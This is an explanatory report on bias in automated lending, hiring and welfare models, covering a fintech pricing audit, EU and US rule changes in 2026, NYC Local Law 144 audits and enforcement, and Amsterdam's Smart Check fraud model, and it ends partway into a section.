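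The audit compared the lender's returns on loans to different groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed this test, which assumes that a lender pricing risk accurately in a competitive market earns about the same return from every group.

Default rates would be a less reliable guide. If a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, the approved applicants in one group might have an average risk of 2% and those in another 8%. The second group would default four times as often, even though the lender applied the same rule to both. The lender can charge riskier borrowers more to cover its losses, so its returns on the two groups should still be similar.

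Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers seem to have paid less for loans than the other three groups, and men less than women.

A model that doesn't use gender can easily cause this. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount if a borrower defaults, and wants an 8% return. Equal numbers of women and men have identical credit files, but 8% of the women and 12% of the men default. The model assigns everyone a 10% risk.

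| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 8% | 12% |
| Interest rate charged | 20% | 20% |
| Lender's return | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Interest rate that would return 8% | 17.4% | 22.7% |

The lender earns its 8% overall and the model's predictions are right on average, so the problem appears only when someone separates the results by gender. Retraining can't fix it in this example because the women's and men's files are identical.

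The model in this example lacks some information that differs between women and men. Coots and colleagues suggest that real credit files may omit whether a borrower has friends or relatives who can help in a crisis, but they stress that this is only one possible explanation.

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same features, without race or gender. The substitute model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's prices fit this pattern. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

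Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations. A cautious lender might want higher returns from riskier borrowers, but this platform set some of its highest return targets for Black borrowers and men, so caution should have made their loans more profitable. Alternatively, Black borrowers and men might be better at turning down expensive offers. The differences remained in a simulation where everyone accepted the first offer, but this is weaker evidence because the simulation relies on a simple formula fitted to people who did take out loans.

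The audit covers only one lender and only the price of its loans. It would not detect discrimination by a lender that refused minority applicants at random but charged the rest fair rates. The borrowers were also due to repay between 2019 and 2022, so the pandemic may have affected some groups in ways no model could have predicted. However, Coots and colleagues cite research that found similar errors in consumer credit scores, so the problem is probably not unique to this lender.

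### Why the lender may not correct the error

When the researchers added inferred race and gender to their model, its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. They estimated how using this model would change approvals and average interest rates:

| Applicants | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | Little change |
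| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

Coots and colleagues conclude that a US lender could not lawfully use this model, because giving it race and gender would be disparate treatment. But keeping the old model could have a disparate impact, since creditworthiness doesn't explain the differences in price. A lender could look for new features that remove the error, but it's unclear what those features would be or whether the lender could collect them.

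Many people would object to this correction even if it were legal, because it would make credit scarcer and more expensive for Black borrowers. By the audit's standard, a price is fair if it matches the borrower's risk, which is a form of calibration. A regulator that wanted more equal approval rates might prefer the uncorrected model.

### What EU law now allows

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex, age and nationality are not among them, so ordinary data protection rules apply. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data to find and correct bias.

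*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. It took effect three days later, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Article 4a covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore test it on its own customers instead of relying on the provider. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers can introduce bias too, and that tools outside the high-risk category, such as those that score applications for public permits, can also exclude people.

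The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
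2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
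6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions could weaken other safeguards. Read literally, the fourth would keep the data from an independent auditor, who would have to rely on the organisation's own calculations. The fifth could make long-term monitoring harder. A bank that corrects its model in March and then deletes the data would need to collect new data to check in September whether the gap had returned.

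The European Commission had proposed a looser test of "necessity". According to National Law Review, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, recommended in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The Council and Parliament adopted the stricter test. The scope is still broad because the article applies to every type of AI system.

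Article 4a permits deployers to test for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias. For standalone systems, that duty applies from December 2027, and lawmakers wanted providers to be able to use sensitive data before then to prepare. The article does not oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity, so a bank that asks may get few answers. It is also an exception only to data protection law, so a bank that set a different cutoff for each ethnic group would still have to comply with equality law.

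### The US rule of July 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026.

Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria now violate ECOA only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group. A lender that chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants would still break the law, but one whose model accidentally overcharged women would not. For personal loans like those in the audit, the rule removes the federal penalty for leaving such an error in place but keeps the ban on using race or gender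 to correct it.

The rule also narrowed an exception that had let lenders use group membership in credit decisions. Under that exception, for-profit lenders could offer special credit programmes to groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow, but they may no longer define those groups by race, colour, national origin or sex.

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that this phrase refers to a lender's reasons. By contrast, the Fair Housing Act also forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to the effect of their actions.

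Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. It also cites a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replies that such a report can't override the text Congress passed.

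The CFPB has a harder time explaining a 2015 Supreme Court decision that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, including in its section on home loans. That section has no "otherwise make unavailable" clause and is worded much like ECOA. The CFPB responds that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA has no comparable exemption.

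The two sides also disagree about how the old test affected lenders. The CFPB argues that fear of liability pushed lenders to consider race when designing their policies, which might be unconstitutional, and that the burden on AI developers could limit the use of AI to expand credit. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, expects the final rule to reduce uncertainty and leave more room for innovative programmes (*Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*). Opponents respond that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing their decisions by race, and that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

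The fintech audit supports the opponents' argument about intent. Women still seem to have paid more than their risk justified, even though the platform had excluded gender from its model, as the law requires. But the audit also gives some support to the CFPB's concern, because the only correction the researchers tested used race and gender.

### What remains of disparate impact

Since July, an applicant's chance of challenging unintended harm has depended on the type of loan and the state:

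| Type of loan | Possible basis for a disparate impact claim |
|---|---|
| Mortgage, home equity loan or home improvement loan | Fair Housing Act, and state law in some states |
| Personal loan, credit card or car loan in a state whose law covers disparate impact | State law |
| The same loans in other states | ECOA, if a court rejects the CFPB's interpretation |

NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. In January 2026, the US housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but NCLC argues that claims would survive because the Supreme Court based them on the Fair Housing Act itself. Unlike ECOA, that act does not cover age or marital status, so an older applicant harmed by a neutral mortgage rule might have to rely on state law.

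Courts have not yet ruled on the CFPB's new rule. Before the rule, two federal appeals courts had accepted that disparate impact applies under ECOA, two had assumed so without deciding, and the Supreme Court had never addressed the question. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, so they could reject the CFPB's.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers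 filed a second lawsuit in October. NCLC is among the organisations representing them.

### Is it still worth looking for a fairer model?

Before the rule, a lender that never searched for a less discriminatory alternative took a legal risk, because a regulator or plaintiff might find one. That risk is now smaller for personal loans, credit cards and car loans. But a lender that uses group data in its search may still face a disparate treatment claim, so the rule has made it relatively safer not to search.

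The CFPB also left lenders unsure whether they may keep inferring applicants' groups to test their own results. Some had asked it to confirm that they could, but it declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws involved. The rule doesn't ban such tests, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page still lists self-testing among the subjects that Regulation B covers.

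Large lenders may not change much. One commenter predicted that banks would keep their compliance programmes because states and private plaintiffs can still sue. A lender that uses the same model nationwide also has to satisfy the strictest state. The incentive to keep these programmes has weakened most for companies that offer only personal loans and avoid states with their own disparate impact laws.

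Two companies with a commercial interest in these searches have joined the Washington lawsuit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) identifies them as BLDS, which provides statistical analysis to financial institutions, and SolasAI, a software developer that also took part in the FinRegLab study. They may expect lenders to buy less of their work under the new rule.

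A trade group that supports the rule argued that lenders don't need legal pressure, because they already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. The audit gives some reason to doubt this. The platform earned more on loans to women than on loans to men, so it had no obvious financial reason to lower women's rates. Adding race and gender to the researchers' model raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. A lender that monitored only profit and overall accuracy would probably not have noticed that it was overcharging women.

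## What happens when a law relies mainly on disclosure?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have their AI hiring tools tested for bias and to publish the results, but it doesn't require them to act on a bad result. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory behind the law, which is that applicants can avoid employers whose tools look biased, and employers will choose fairer tools because a bad result could lead to a lawsuit. If this works, disclosure will reduce bias without the city having to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

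### What employers must test and publish

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer that uses one must:

- have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before using it
- post a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

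The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial stake in a company that did. The audit must give the adverse impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

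The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

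Suppose two employers use the same tool and weigh its score against an interview and work experience:

| | Tool's score | Interview | Experience | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Employer 2 | 33% | 34% | 33% | No, unless the score can overrule the rest |

Both companies assess candidates with the same model, but only candidates at Employer 1 have a right to a notice and a published audit. No one outside Employer 2 can see its weights, and many employers have never written any down.

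Each employer makes this judgement for itself. The city's first proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA (2024), an accountants' association. It cites the co-founder of an audit firm, who said many employers claim an exemption because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions. Human involvement alone doesn't exempt a tool under the rules, since the tool can have the most weight even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

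The definition allows employers to use human oversight to avoid an audit. An employer may rely less on the tool, which could be an improvement, or it may just describe its process differently. Recruiters who formally make the decision can still follow the AI closely, as people did when they screened similar CVs in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the results.

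### Searching 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested how much an ordinary job applicant could learn from the law. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added large internship providers and companies from an earlier search, and removed businesses far from New York. They then drew a random sample of 391 employers.

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked everything the students found.

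| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study can't show that. Wright and colleagues give seven possible explanations for a missing document:

1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
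2. It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
3. It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
4. It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
5. It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
6. It sends notices by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

When an employer publishes no audit, the public can't tell whether it is illegally withholding one or has no tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Without knowing how many employers the law covers, researchers can't calculate what share of them comply.

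When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

The sample favours employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. Later evidence suggests that audits remained rare. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, and 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

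### What missing data can hide

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The city requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but excludes them from the ratios.

In the city's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), a ratio of 0.84. The tool also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown.

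Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far a group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

They divide each limit by the highest known selection rate, which they hold fixed. The table shows the results of this method for the city's example, first without and then with the assumption that about 38 people in the unknown group are Black, the same share as in the known group.

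| Who is in the unknown group | Black applicants selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the audit | 170 of 390 | 0.84 |
| 250 Black applicants, none selected | 170 of 640 | 0.51 |
| 250 Black applicants, all selected | 420 of 640 | 1.27 |
| 38 Black applicants, none selected | 170 of 428 | 0.77 |
| 38 Black applicants, all selected | 208 of 428 | 0.94 |

As few as 22 rejected Black applicants among the 250 would push the ratio below 0.8, the benchmark in the four-fifths rule.

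Among audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. The first figure overstates the problem, because the same unknown people can't belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues doubt the second assumption too, since people who decline to give their race may differ from those who give it. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate of the unknown group, which the law doesn't require. If the tool had selected half of the 250, the most extreme cases in the table would be impossible.

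Ratios can also mislead when a group is very small. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, so their selection rate is 0.79 times that of white men. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading numbers, but it often means that the audit reports no results for Indigenous applicants.

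### Whose applicants are in the audit?

Employers that use the same tool can pool their data for a single audit. This helps those with few applicants, but it can hide a problem at one company, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer 2 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled audit | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

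Both employers could post the 0.94. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include some of the same results.

The rule for scoring tools creates another gap between the audit and actual hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the audit ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

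When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. One audit in the sample used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so such a test would show almost no gap between groups, no matter how biased the real tool was.

Despite these weaknesses, the audits reveal some disparities. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. Wright and colleagues had found a much smaller share, nine of 386, but they counted individual ratios. An audit with 20 ratios needs just one low figure to count towards the 53%. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involve race, alone or combined with sex. Whether a ratio falls above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether there is discrimination.

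### The employer publishes, but the provider built the tool

The law places its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from a provider. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not providers based elsewhere. As a result, employers and their auditors usually lack both the training data and access to the model's inner workings.

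This makes it harder to use a bad audit result to make the tool fairer, and a ratio can't show whether the provider or the employer needs to act. If the model itself penalises Black applicants, the provider can retrain it, while the employer can only complain, change its cutoff or cancel the contract. If the gap comes from one employer's very high cutoff, the provider may never see it.

A useful audit would therefore need to report both the provider's results across all its customers and the results at the cutoff each employer uses. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits identify the version of the tool and explain how the data were combined. Like Cen and Alur, they also want auditors to have more access to the tools.

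Even two audits of the same tool are hard to compare if they omit its version number. If the tool's ratio for Black applicants rises from 0.75 to 0.85 in a year, the provider may have reduced its bias, or the applicant pool may have changed. Employers can also replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies. They recommend a public register that keeps every audit.

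### Why an employer might hide its results

An employer with a low ratio risks a fine if it withholds the audit. Publishing the audit follows city law but gives a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim under other laws.

Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.7 raises the chance of a $1 million lawsuit by 3 percentage points, which costs the company $30,000 on average. At $1,500 a day, the maximum fine for a full year is $547,500. If the chance of paying it is 1%, withholding the audit costs $5,475 on average, so a company that cares only about money would withhold it. At a 10% chance, withholding costs $54,750 and publishing becomes cheaper. Stronger enforcement would also give the company more reason to fix the tool, which avoids both costs.

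Wright and colleagues argue that lawsuits can cost much more than the city's fines. They cite a settlement in which a company paid $365,000 because its system automatically rejected older applicants. That is less than the maximum annual fine, so it doesn't support their claim, but the maximum matters little if the city rarely fines anyone.

There is some evidence that employers hold audits back. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer removed an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. If employers mostly publish good results, the average published ratio will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

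Lawmakers could protect employers from lawsuits based on audits they publish, but this would weaken the legal threat that is supposed to encourage fairer tools. A better compromise might be to make employers file every audit with the city. Employers could then no longer keep bad audits from the regulator, although they would still have reason to avoid commissioning audits.

*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that other employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It isn't clear whether this helps applicants. Recruiters at Jobindex came closer to gender parity than the AI's top candidates did, but professionals in the European Commission's experiment favoured Germans even without AI. No one has to publish an audit of human recruiters, so applicants in New York can't compare them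 with the tools.

### Waiting for complaints

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the department invites people to report an employer that didn't get an audit, post a summary or give notice. Most applicants can't know about these violations. Someone who never received a notice has no particular reason to think that a tool rejected them.

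The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department, the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and produced the apparently duplicated results described above.)

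The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. These are not court findings, and one company may account for several.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review would have missed any employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. Checking those employers would take interviews, records or demonstrations of their hiring systems.

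In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then head of the department, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. The department had asked the city's technology office for help writing the rules. But according to DLA Piper's account of the Comptroller's findings, it did not consult that office or use its own formal procedure when it later reviewed companies' audits.

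The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That isn't very reassuring, because the department waits for complaints, and an ineffective complaint system would also produce little evidence. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

### What the city has changed

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the technology office. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not agree to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had identified, but said it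 might review some. These refusals leave the main weakness in place, because the department can still miss employers that nobody reports, however well it handles complaints.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn of 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In May, a council member had introduced a bill to create a city AI office with its own complaint portal, Hoodline reported.

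More investigators would help the city find missing audits, but Local Law 144 still wouldn't require employers to do anything about a low ratio. By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has, since January 2026, both required employers to give notice when they use AI and banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Colorado drops its duty of care

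Colorado has moved towards disclosure. A 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' impact. In May 2026, before these duties took effect, the state replaced them with SB 26-189, which relies on notices, explanations and human review.

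The new approach has practical advantages. Checking whether a company sent a notice is easier than checking whether it took reasonable care, and a small employer that leases a tool may be unable to assess it properly. An explanation or a review can also help a rejected applicant directly, for example by correcting a wrong employment date. Governor Jared Polis complained when he signed the 2024 law that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. Federal regulators later raised the same objection to disparate impact in lending.

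The main disadvantage of the replacement duties is that they deal with people one at a time. An impact assessment can compare thousands of men and women before a company uses a system, but an explanation or review of a single case rarely reveals a pattern. Human review also happens only after the system has made a recommendation, and many people will never ask for it.

New York's law requires companies to disclose results by group, while Colorado's requires them to disclose the reasons for individual decisions. Neither law sets a specific target for reducing bias, so the pressure to fix a biased tool has to come from other discrimination laws or from customers.

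### Does disclosure help people game the system?

Organisations often defend secrecy by arguing that people who know how a model works will change their answers to get a better result. A simple model shows when this is likely. Suppose a favourable decision is worth b to an applicant, changing a feature costs c, and the applicant believes there is a probability q that the change will make the difference. The change is worthwhile if:

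q × b > c

Suppose a job interview is worth $1,000 to an applicant who, without seeing the selection rule, gives any particular change to their application a 20% chance of working. Publishing the rule raises that to 100% for a change that is certain to work. Adding a keyword to a CV costs $5, so the applicant will do it even if the rule is secret. A $600 certificate is worth getting only if the rule is public, and a $2,000 course is not worth taking either way. Secrecy therefore deters only changes that cost between $200 and $1,000, and some of those, such as a certificate that teaches a useful skill, would make the applicant a better candidate.

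An organisation can also account for gaming when it sets its cutoff. Suppose applicants with a true score of at least 70 are qualified, and anyone can easily inflate their score by up to 10 points. If the employer announces a cutoff of 80, every qualified applicant can reach it and nobody else can. If it keeps the cutoff secret, a qualified applicant with a true score of 72 may add only 5 points and fail. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, hiding a model makes its decisions less accurate.

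The example works only if everyone can add the same number of points. If one group can afford coaching and another can add only 5 points, qualified people in the second group with true scores from 70 to 74 will fail. But secrecy can be unfair in the same way, because people with friends at the company or a paid adviser may learn the rule anyway.

Gaming is a more serious concern in fraud detection, where some people are trying to avoid being caught. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency gave this reason when it refused to give journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet details of a model that selected benefit claims for investigation. In a 2024 investigation, the journalists used data from another source and found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

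An agency may have good reason to hide an exact cutoff or a feature that is easy to fake, but it has much less reason to hide error rates by group. A fraudster who learns that the model wrongly flags 12% of women and 6% of men still doesn't know which answers to change. The ratios that New York employers publish don't reveal that either, so the risk of gaming is a poor reason to withhold such figures. Amsterdam disclosed far more than these figures about its welfare model.

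## What happened when Amsterdam used all three together?

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city debiased it, chose a type of model that people can read, opened it to outsiders and had staff check its output. The city abandoned it after a live pilot.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with Smart Check's developers and critics.

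### What the city wanted and what it built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Payments may be late during an investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. The city predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

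Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 features, including their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

Amsterdam's model was an explainable boosting machine, which scores each feature separately and adds up the results. A developer can see how much having a third address adds to a person's total score, but not whether migrants are more likely to have three addresses, so the city still needed data on nationality to test for bias.

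*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes three stages of human review after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

### Who approved it and who objected

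The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

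The council also objected to using year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The developers removed age and some other features but continued with the project, so the welfare recipients could influence which features the model used but not whether the city used it. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

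### One model, four different pictures

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model. A wrong flag is one on an application that did not need investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
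| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |

Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the model flagged 346 Dutch applicants, 137 wrongly, and 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants, so by that measure the model looks biased against them.

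The measures are connected:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = false positive rate × share needing no investigation

For Dutch applicants, 34.58% × 39.60% gives 13.7%. Working backwards from the false positive rate shows that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. The false positive rate shows the largest gap because the model wrongly flagged 177 non-Dutch applicants out of only about 403 who needed no investigation.

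The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that as a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the people it doesn't flag needed no investigation.

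The false positive share can understate the burden on applicants who needed no investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants in this group, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

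### How the city reweighted the data

The developers had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. To reduce the bias, they reweighted those records so that nationality would no longer be linked to whether an application deserved investigation. The table applies the standard weights to invented numbers.

| Past cases | Actual | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 280 | 312 | 1.11 |
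| Western, did not | 320 | 288 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 240 | 208 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, did not | 160 | 192 | 1.20 |

Before reweighting, 47% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases needed investigation. Afterwards, both figures were 52%. This should make the model less likely to treat a feature as a sign that a case needs investigation just because the feature is common among migrants.

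Reweighting treats the whole difference between the groups as something to remove. That makes sense if caseworkers were quicker to see a problem in a migrant's file. But if migrants really made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them, reweighting discards useful information.

In the city's tests, reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, as intended. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

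The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city missed this because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

### Improving one measure need not worsen another

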